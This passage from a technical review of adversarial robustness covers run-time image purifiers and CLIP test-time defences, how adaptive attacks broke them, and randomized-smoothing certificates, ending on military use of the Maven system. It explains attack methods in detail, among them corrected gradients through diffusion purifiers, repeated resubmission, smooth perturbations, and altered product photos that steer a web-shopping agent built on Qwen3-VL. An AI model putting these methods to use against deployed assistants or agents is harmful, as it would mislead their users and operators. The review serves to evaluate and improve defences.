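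ΔCLIP took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. To save computation, Wang and colleagues showed the model nearly 90% of its training images at 112 by 112 pixels, which gives 64 patches instead of the 576 at full size. They also used only two attack steps per image in this stage. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 took another day and a half on 32 smaller graphics processors. Malik and colleagues found that three attack steps were enough for this stage, since five gave slightly worse results.

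Most users don't have to repeat the compute-intensive adversarial training of an encoder, because the AdvXL encoders are public and Wang and colleagues planned to release theirs. But public robust encoders also help attackers, because they can be better surrogates than ordinary CLIP, as in Mei and colleagues' attack on Qwen-VL.

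## Run-time defences and their re-evaluation

Adversarial training at web scale takes a large cluster, and developers have to repeat it for each new encoder. Run-time defences avoid this by processing each image or adjusting the model at inference. Users can add them to an existing encoder or assistant, and some have higher published scores than adversarial training. Most of these scores come from the teams that designed the defences. When other researchers attacked the same defences knowing how they worked, robust accuracy usually fell sharply.

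Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated earlier run-time defences built for ordinary image classifiers. None of those they examined significantly improved on static defences, and some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect while taking more computing time. Newer run-time defences rely on diffusion models or on CLIP itself.

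### Masked gradients and random answers

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. PGD then stalls, and an image counts as robust only because the search failed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives an example from the earlier generation of defences. A defence called SODEF seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 57.8% when the attack used approximate gradients. With exact gradients, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without SODEF.

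Randomness causes a different problem. If a defence adds fresh noise to every image, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a single run may point the attacker in a poor direction. The attacker can average over N runs:

g = (1/N) Σₙ ∇L(f(P(x, rₙ)), y),

where P is the defence, rₙ its random noise in run n, and f the classifier. This is expectation over transformation, the method used for printed patches, with the defence's noise in place of changing camera views. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of N, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

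A randomised defence also gives an attacker several chances with the same image. If it classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. A test that submits each image once can find 70% robust accuracy in two very different cases. If the defence always gets the same 70% of images right and the rest wrong, resubmitting them does not help the attacker. But if it gets each image right 70% of the time, it classifies only about 3% of them (0.7¹⁰) correctly ten times in a row. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the effect of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

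### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a three-step method that uses a diffusion model to clean attacked images before classification.

1. Add random noise z to the image x, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. The number α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise.
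2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process, which removes the noise in many small steps.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

Each small step in the reverse process changes the image by

dx = −½β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw,

where β(t) sets the amount of noise at time t, dw is new random noise, and s is the network's estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Time runs backwards, so dt is negative and the step moves the image toward what the model has learned that pictures look like.

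The added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation. In a standard setup that Lee and Kim used, the noise had a typical size of about 41 units on the 0–255 scale, five times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. But too much noise also destroys the image's content. Lee and Kim found that as they added more noise, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose at first and then fell.

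The proof concerns whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that the classifier will label any particular cleaned image correctly. Noise levels low enough to preserve the picture also leave some difference between clean and attacked images, which an attacker can try to make as damaging as possible.

### From 71% to 45%

Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the best adversarially trained classifiers of the time. Their evaluation included adaptive attacks, but computing gradients through DiffPure was hard. Kang, Song and Li (2023) explain in *DiffAttack* that the defence runs a deep network hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a companion equation for the gradient,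 but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate.

Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that they could compute gradients directly through the shorter process. With one classifier, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients computed this way. With a larger classifier, accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 66.1% under AutoAttack and 51.1% under PGD with the new gradients averaged over 20 runs.

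Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. DISCO, the strongest of the simple filters that Jia and colleagues tried on commercial assistants, had 47.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker approximated its gradient and 0% when the attacker used the true gradient. GDMP guides the reverse process so that the cleaned image stays similar to the input. One version of this guidance raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.7% to 93.8% and made almost no difference under an approximate-gradient attack. Under PGD with better gradients, it cut robust accuracy from 38.4% to 6.9%, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the perturbation.

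DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, lowered DiffPure's accuracy to about 45%. It stores only the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which saves memory without approximating the process. It also gives the attacker a goal at intermediate steps. If xₜ is the image at noise level t while DiffPure adds noise, and x′ₜ the image at the same level while it removes noise, the attack maximizes

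E over t of [ w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ],

where d is a distance and w(t) a weight. Pushing the two apart makes the diffusion model reconstruct the picture badly, and the signal passes through fewer layers than one from the classifier. The 2024 paper on ADBM, a later purifier, also put DiffPure's accuracy at about 45%.

### Ten chances instead of one

These tests mostly purified each finished adversarial image once. According to *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), the 2024 attack DiffHammer introduced a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds if the classifier gets any of ten purified copies wrong. By this count, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 22.7% accuracy. The limit of ten represents a system that blocks a user after repeated attempts, such as a login page. An attacker trying to get past a spam filter may have many more attempts.

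Kassis and colleagues found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks, including DiffHammer. In some cases, rounding could make the attack run the diffusion model at slightly different diffusion times when computing the image and when computing its gradient. After they corrected such errors, an ordinary attack with no additions for diffusion models reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.2%.

The counting rule probably explains more of this fall than the better gradients do. When Kassis and colleagues purified each finished image only once, their corrected attack left DiffPure with 48.1%, about the same as in the 2023 tests. That experiment used only ten attack steps, compared with up to 100 in the stricter one, so the shorter attack may explain some of the difference.

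A defender could stop attackers from benefiting from resubmission by using the same noise every time. Lucas and colleagues tried this with DiffPure and measured 67% robust accuracy, compared with 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%. They concluded that most of DiffPure's protection comes from removing noise, which does not require randomness. But later attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy far below 88%, so the 21-point gap may only mean that fresh noise interfered with the attack they used. Fixed noise also makes the defence easier to test, but it does not make the purifier itself more reliable.

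### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

DiffPure's designers expected the reverse process to return an attacked image to the range of natural pictures. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit this process, because the network that estimates how to remove noise is itself a learned model whose output depends on the attacked image. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole defence can therefore search for an input that makes the diffusion model generate a picture that the classifier mislabels.

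They present this as a theorem in which the attack optimizes the diffusion model's parameters at every step. These "parameters" represent how the network behaves on a given input. The attacker changes them only by changing the image, and the model's actual weights stay fixed. The theorem explains how the attack could work, but only experiments can show how often a small perturbation succeeds this way.

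The experiments partly support the argument. If an ordinary attack can already steer the diffusion model, special additions should be unnecessary. Kassis and colleagues gave the ordinary attack, DiffAttack and DiffHammer the same corrected gradients and took a majority vote over ten copies. DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy under both the ordinary attack and DiffAttack, and 38.3% under DiffHammer. With GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the ordinary attack, while DiffAttack was slightly stronger. On ImageNet, one classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under DiffAttack and 32.8% under the ordinary attack. Each test used only 256 images, so a difference of two or three points means little.

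### Majority vote and smoother perturbations

A defender can purify an image several times and take the most common answer, so that one bad purification doesn't decide the result. Kassis and colleagues proposed this majority vote, which raised DiffPure's accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5% under the ordinary attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, two classifiers protected by DiffPure had accuracies of 29.7% and 32.8% with a majority vote over eight copies.

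A different kind of perturbation then defeated the vote. Ordinary attacks often change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and DiffPure's noise easily masks such fine patterns. The new attack blends each pixel with its neighbours, using separate weights for every pixel. It adjusts these weights along with a direct change to the image. This produces smoother changes that cover larger areas and survive most purifications. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 3.1%, even with a vote over 128 copies, and on ImageNet it fell to 0% for all three classifiers.

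The smooth attack has no pixel budget and instead limits the change by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a neural network, at a threshold where earlier work had found changes hard to notice. The 3.1% is therefore not comparable with results at 8/255. The attack also reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier to 0.8%, so the weakness is not specific to purification. But Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as protection against unforeseen kinds of attack, which include this one.

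The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the tests improved. All rows use a WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional classifier, and all but the last use a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Attack | Rule for the final answer | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purification | About 71 |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, better gradients | One purification | 66.1 |
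| Lee and Kim | PGD averaged over 20 runs | One purification | 51.1 |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | One purification | About 45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.5 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | All ten must be right | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth perturbation, no pixel budget | Majority of 128 | 3.1 |

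### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim responded by redesigning the purifier. They cleaned each image eight times in a row, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combined the predictions from ten such runs. This raised the larger classifier's accuracy under PGD from 51.1% to 56.9%. An adversarially trained classifier of the same size scored 69.0% in their comparison.

MimicDiffusion, from 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the generation of a new one. The original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of over 92%. Kassis and colleagues found that this evaluation had missed the path from the image through the guidance to the classifier, because standard software does not compute the second derivatives needed for this path by default. When they included it, accuracy fell to between 2.7% and 4.3% if one misclassified copy out of 128 counted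 as a failure, and to between 25.8% and 27.7% under a majority vote. The newer method was thus less robust than DiffPure.

Purification does not combine well with adversarial training. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the classifier's robust accuracy dropped from 69.0% to 58.2%, or to 53.0% with more noise. The classifier had learned to resist perturbed photographs but had not learned to handle the slightly altered images that a diffusion model produces. Adding a second defence can also give the attacker another model to exploit.

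### Purifying what a software agent sees

Most purifiers were designed for small pictures of single objects. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested them in November 2026 on an agent built on Qwen3-VL. The agent had to choose one of five products on a web page, and the attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent pick it. The changes could be as large as 64/255, which is visible but leaves the products recognizable. One group of these attacks fooled the undefended agent on 37 of 60 pages.

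The purifier Divide-and-Conquer, in a fast version with four denoising steps, kept accuracy at 85.0% (95% interval 76.7% to 92.5%). Of the simple filters that did no more harm on unaltered pages than the purifier, the best kept accuracy at 40.0%. Strong JPEG compression kept it at 68.3% but lowered it by 7.5 points on unaltered pages, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the areas that the assistant attends to most. This targeting made no measurable difference on the web pages, where the protection came from the overall amount of noise.

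The harm to ordinary images depended mainly on resolution. Earlier purifiers shrink every image to 256 by 256 pixels, the input size of their diffusion model. When Lin and colleagues did this to photographs containing text, the agent's accuracy on questions about them fell by 35.7 points, a larger loss than many attacks could cause. The loss was only 4.0 points when they instead divided the photographs into overlapping tiles at full resolution and voted over 20 purifications.

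The 85.0% applies to attackers who know the agent's model but not the purifier, so it is weak evidence of how the purifier would perform against an attacker who plans for it. In an earlier test that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers included compression in their search.

### Using CLIP to defend itself

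Several defences for CLIP need no diffusion model. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, observed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They call this "false stability", and their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), uses it to detect attacks. TTC adds noise n to image x and measures

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

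where f is CLIP's image encoder. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and leaves it with only the random noise. If τ is lower, TTC looks for a change of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position. This is the same search as in the encoder attacks that need no label, but here the defender uses it to escape from a position the attacker chose.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over 16 datasets under ten steps of PGD. The clean results are from the test at 1/255.

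| Method | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise added | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Average over flips and crops | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 20.6 |
| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 6.5 |

TTC's apparent advantage over adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, comes from an unequal comparison. The attacker had full access to TeCoA's weights and attacked that model directly, but computed the perturbations for TTC on ordinary CLIP, without knowing about the counterattack. Simply averaging over flipped and cropped copies of the image achieved most of the same gain at 1/255, which suggests that these perturbations are easy to disrupt when the attacker does not expect it.

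Correct guesses also raise the averages. On PCAM, a set of microscope images with two categories, CLIP gets 52.0% right without an attack, little better than chance. TTC raised accuracy under attack on this set from 0.1% to 52.9%, which accounts for over three points of its average gain across the 16 datasets. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports a similar problem with other defences, some of whose apparent successes were images that CLIP had misclassified before any attack. Its remedy is to attack only images that CLIP first classifies correctly.

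Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT) adjusts the text instead of the image. It makes many altered views of the picture, such as crops, and keeps those for which CLIP's predictions are most confident. As *T-VSS* (2026) describes, it then tunes the text prompts to make the predictions on these views more confident still. In symbols, it minimizes the average entropy

(1/|S|) Σᵢ [ −Σₖ pᵢₖ log pᵢₖ ],

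where S is the set of selected views and pᵢₖ is the probability of category k for view i. The final answer combines the views. In a September 2026 comparison in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 0.6% to 60.0%, compared with 35.8% for TTC. It also raised accuracy on clean pictures slightly, whereas TTC lowered it by 13 points.

Augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction (ATAC) changes the embedding directly. It measures how the embedding shifts when the picture is altered in several ways. If the shifts point in similar directions, ATAC moves the embedding in that shared direction, on the assumption that this brings it closer to the correct one.

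### Attacking the signal that triggers the defence

The usual test of such defences favours them. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), researchers usually compute the attack on undefended CLIP and then check whether the defence can undo its effect. The paper argues that this is realistic because attackers may know the public model but not what a user has added to it. Some attackers may indeed lack that knowledge, but this is a weak reason to rely on a defence whose method is public.

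*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-tested six recent run-time defences for CLIP, and all six failed under basic adaptive attacks. The defences all assume that some measurement differs between clean and attacked images, and use it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD, creates adversarial images for which this measurement is misleading. CLIP-MAD does not need full gradients through the defence, and other attacks can incorporate it. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the defences' robustness.

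TTC shows why this assumption is dangerous. Its τ is such a measurement, and an attacker can compute it as easily as the defender. If an adversarial image keeps τ above 0.2, TTC adds only random noise, and with noise alone CLIP's accuracy was 3.9% at 1/255. The defender could raise the threshold so that TTC counterattacks nearly every image. When Xing and colleagues doubled it to 0.4, accuracy under their attack rose from 39.2% to 44.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 59.8% to 47.8%.

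An attacker could also include the counterattack in the search. Xing and colleagues describe how to do this by approximating the counterattack with a single gradient step, but report no results. Breaking TTC may not require a tailored attack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that TTC collapses under AutoAttack, performing only marginally better than undefended CLIP. *TTP* (2025) found that τ was also poor at distinguishing attacked images from clean ones on other datasets and models.

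R-TPT and ATAC rely on other signals, which an attacker can also target. For R-TPT, the obvious approach is to make CLIP confidently wrong on most image crops. M-Attack already optimizes over random crops for a different purpose, so this would need no new technique. For ATAC, the attacker would try to make the shifts point in different directions or toward a wrong category.

Newer CLIP defences try to repair TTC's weaknesses. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* replaces the fixed threshold with a counterattack guided by several views of the image. *Beyond False Stability* adds a better test for deciding when TTC or R-TPT should intervene. CLIP-MAD exploits this kind of decision, and the paper's evaluation again assumes an attacker who does not know about the defence. Until someone tests these methods against an attacker who fully understands them, their scores measure protection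 only against uninformed attackers.

### Surviving gains and computing time

DiffPure with a majority vote still offers real protection against attacks within a pixel budget. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier keeps almost no accuracy at 8/255, while DiffPure with a majority vote over ten purified copies kept 38.3% under the most effective attack that Kassis and colleagues ran at that budget. But the record adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% on the same benchmark, and it classifies each image in a single pass. DiffPure avoids the computation needed for adversarial training but requires more computation for every image it classifies.

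For CLIP, the evidence for lasting gains is weaker. Even against attackers who did not know about it, TTC kept only 12.7% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. ΔCLIP kept 60.0% at that budget against attackers who had its weights, though it is a much larger model. TTC did improve some adversarially fine-tuned encoders. With FARE, it raised average accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but these attackers did not know about TTC either.

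A run-time defence can still be useful against attackers who reuse perturbations computed on a public model, because they must either find out what the defender has added or build perturbations that still work after many possible changes. The newest transfer attacks on commercial assistants already produce such perturbations to some extent, since their images often still worked after simple filters that the attackers had not planned for.

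The defences vary widely in how much computing they need. With two counterattack steps, TTC runs the image encoder forwards four times and backwards twice, so it needs roughly six times as much computing as ordinary classification. With the five steps used against larger perturbations, it needs about twelve times as much. For each image, R-TPT has to encode many views and then tune the prompts.

DiffPure is much slower, and Nie and colleagues acknowledged that it is unsuitable for real-time tasks. A majority vote over ten copies requires ten times as much computation. Fewer denoising steps reduce the delay. In Lin and colleagues' test on photographs containing text, Divide-and-Conquer took 63.7 seconds per purification with 200 steps and 1.4 seconds with four. The four-step version needed 20 purifications to limit the loss of accuracy to 4.0 points, which would take about 28 seconds per photograph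 if run one after another.

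## What randomized smoothing with diffusion models can prove

A better attack could lower DiffPure's robust accuracy again. Randomized smoothing also relies on noise, but it comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Public diffusion models have made such proofs possible for many more photographs, though only for small perturbations.

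### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. It makes many copies of an image x, adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then a perturbation δ cannot change g's answer as long as

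‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 1.16.

The proof works because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier with vote share p would lose the most votes from the move. It is one whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and its vote share falls from p to

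Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The winning class's vote share under the worst-case classifier stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Any other classifier with the same p gives that class at least as large a share, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. In the example, the winning class keeps at least 91% of the votes under a perturbation of size 0.5 and at least 55% under one of size 1.1.

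Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender counts votes and uses a statistical lower bound, usually with 99.9% confidence. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, the bound on p is only 0.9993, and the radius R cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Certifying a larger radius takes more noise or many more copies, and more noise makes the picture harder to recognize.

The theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

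### Putting a denoiser in front

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so their votes scatter across classes and the radius shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier's weights. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together serve as f. The denoiser has to remove only the known random noise, not the attacker's perturbation.

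Adding the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 4% to 33% at radius 0.5. Training the denoiser with other networks instead of the protected one gave 31%, so a user can apply the method to a service whose weights are secret. Salman and colleagues applied it to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, trained nothing at all. They combined a public diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a public classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. With α as in DiffPure, they matched the diffusion model's noise level to σ by choosing the step at which

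σ² = (1 − α)/α,

scaled the noisy image by √α, and had the model estimate the clean image in a single pass. The usual procedure of many small steps produced sharper pictures but sometimes invented details that changed what the picture showed.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The last row shows, in units of 1/255, the largest equal change to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image that stays within each radius.

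| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, off-the-shelf classifier | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Best specially trained classifiers before 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues, no training | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
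| Equal change to every value | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.97 |

Carlini and colleagues' method does much better than earlier ones at small radii. Its smoothed classifier is also more accurate on unaltered pictures, with 82.8% accuracy at the lowest noise level compared with 67% for the classifier trained on noise. At radii 1.5 and 2.0, their own figures show an earlier method slightly ahead, although they write that theirs beats all earlier ones up to radius 2.0.

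Later work improved the results at larger radii. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached 53.0% at radius 1.5 by adding local smoothing to a diffusion model. The 2025 figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues. They searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and fine-tuned a smaller BEiT classifier on the resulting pictures. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 62% to 74%. These results come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points.

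### Denoiser or classifier?

Carlini and colleagues changed both the denoiser and the classifier, and their ImageNet results do not show how much each change contributed. Results on CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0.5, in per cent.

| Denoiser | Classifier | Off the shelf | Fine-tuned on denoised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-trained | ResNet-110 | 41.0 | – |
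| Diffusion model | ResNet-110 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| Diffusion model | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Diffusion model | ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 63.0 | 65.5 |

The diffusion model accounts for about 4 of the 22 points between the first and last off-the-shelf results, and the better classifiers account for about 18. Fine-tuning reduces the pretrained transformer's lead over the Wide-ResNet from 7.3 points to 1.7. Pretraining therefore seems to help largely by making the classifier robust to the denoiser's errors, which a little training on denoised images can also do.

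This split probably understates the denoiser's contribution, because Salman and colleagues had trained theirs to preserve the labels of the classifier it protected. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and varied only the denoiser's training. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on denoised pictures was 60.1% with a denoiser trained on that noise level alone and 72.3% with one trained on a diffusion model's full range of noise levels. Both the classifier and the denoiser thus benefit from broad training, but how much each contributes on ImageNet is unknown.

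### What a radius of 0.5 covers

A perturbation of 4/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean size of

(4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1,

twelve times a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 0.5 changes each value by only a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The 71.1% is therefore not comparable with the 62% robust accuracy of the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard at 4/255, which no proof supports but which concerns much larger perturbations. With 10,000 copies, certifying a radius of 6.1 would take noise with σ of at least 1.9, nearly twice the whole range from black to white.

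An attacker can also concentrate the change. As Cohen and colleagues illustrate, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 units in one pixel or 25 units in each of 100 pixels. A printed patch makes a far larger change, with a Euclidean size of about 43 if it covers 5% of the picture and shifts each value there by half the full range.

Proofs against patches need to limit where the attacker can make changes, not how large the changes are. Randomized ablation, one such method, hides most pixels at random in each copy of the image, so that many copies contain no altered pixels. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which covers mixtures of different kinds of change, cites it as a certificate for sparse attacks. But if a patch covers 5% of the image, a copy that shows just 14 random pixels will more often than not include an altered one.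 Proofs for patches can do better by using the fact that the altered pixels are next to each other. If the classifier sees one vertical strip 20 pixels wide at a time, a patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 69 of the 224 possible strips, so it cannot change the result of the vote if the winning class has a large enough lead among the other strips. The defender has to assume a maximum patch size in advance.

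### Certifying CLIP

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding instead of a label, so that one proof can serve several tasks. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies and compare the result with the embedding of the clean image. If S is the average of (1 + cosine similarity)/2 between noisy and clean embeddings, then under any perturbation δ that is small enough for the bound to be positive, the similarity remains at least

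2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) − 1.

One method keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds a small denoiser before the encoder and a network that corrects the embedding after it. On a test with only 50 ImageNet categories and a trained output layer, this method certified 72.6% of images at radius 0.5, about the same as ordinary smoothing (73.3%). The figure was 37.0% with neither addition and 61.5% with the denoiser alone.

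Zero-shot use is much harder to certify because the margins between CLIP's text embeddings are thin. When CLIP had to pick the right caption for a COCO photograph, it succeeded 56.1% of the time without smoothing, but Xia and colleagues could certify the right choice for at most 9.3% of photographs at radius 0.5. In the earlier example of the truck and the bus, the image embedding lies about 3 degrees from the boundary. The attacked embedding is certain to stay on the right side only if its similarity to the clean one exceeds 0.9987, and noise alone usually moves the embedding further than that.

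Xia and colleagues also put their smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5. It raised caption accuracy from 1% to 63% under M-Attack at 16/255, with the attacker given access to the encoder and the added networks. The 63% is an empirical result, measured with eight noisy copies at a perturbation size far outside the certified range.

### Segmentation and free-text answers

For segmentation, the defender can treat each pixel as a separate classification. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes how the model abstains on pixels where the top category's share of the votes is below a threshold. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) combines this approach with off-the-shelf diffusion models and segmentation networks, and notes that confidence is much lower for a whole region than for a single pixel. At 99.9%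 confidence per pixel, an average of up to 50 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture could have false certificates, so the proof does not guarantee an object's complete outline.

Free-text answers break the vote itself. If an assistant words its answer differently for each noisy copy, every answer is a class of its own and none gets a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, had a second language model sort the answers of LLaVA 1.6 into "harmful" and "harmless", then certified the majority. For a judge with error rate e, they convert the measured bound q into a bound on the true share of the majority class:

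p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

They conclude that q is a safe bound whenever q is above one half and the judge is right more than half the time. This assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions. If it instead misses 20% of harmful answers and never misjudges a harmless one, it will label 52% of a model's answers harmless when 60% are harmful, and the majority vote will certify the model as harmless. Without the assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the judge's majority verdict will not change.

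Even a correct certificate of this kind covers only a category, not the details of a description, and it assumes that the attacker alters only the image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods largely cannot certify a whole assistant, including how it combines image with text and generates its answer.

### Computing time and abstention

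Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies for ImageNet and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 when processing images in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph would take about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds cover a whole batch, or about four hours if they apply to each copy.

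Using fewer copies saves time but reduces the radius. Seferis and colleagues estimate that n copies preserve about 1 − 5.4/√n of the average radius at 99.9% confidence, which is 46% with 100 copies and 83% with 1,000. LLaVA took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000 on four A100s.

A user who needs only an answer can skip calculating a radius and take a vote over fewer noisy copies. The classifier of Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. With 1,000 copies it abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 on 1%.

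An attacker can cause abstentions deliberately. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of size 1.1 is inside the certified radius, so the theorem guarantees that it cannot change the majority class. But it may reduce the majority to 55%, which is too close to a tie to detect reliably with 100 votes, so the classifier may abstain.

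## What foundation models change for military perception and targeting

Almost all the evidence so far comes from civilian models and images. Whether it applies to a military system depends on which models the system runs and what an opponent can find out about them, neither of which can be determined from contract announcements or user numbers.

### Maven, the mapping agency and satellites

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's AI-enabled program for managing battlefield information. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. In 2024, a five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026, it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use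 Maven Smart System*). An official said it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

These figures show how far an error could spread, but not how the software recognizes objects. They also don't show whether any of its vision models is a foundation model or is derived from a public encoder.

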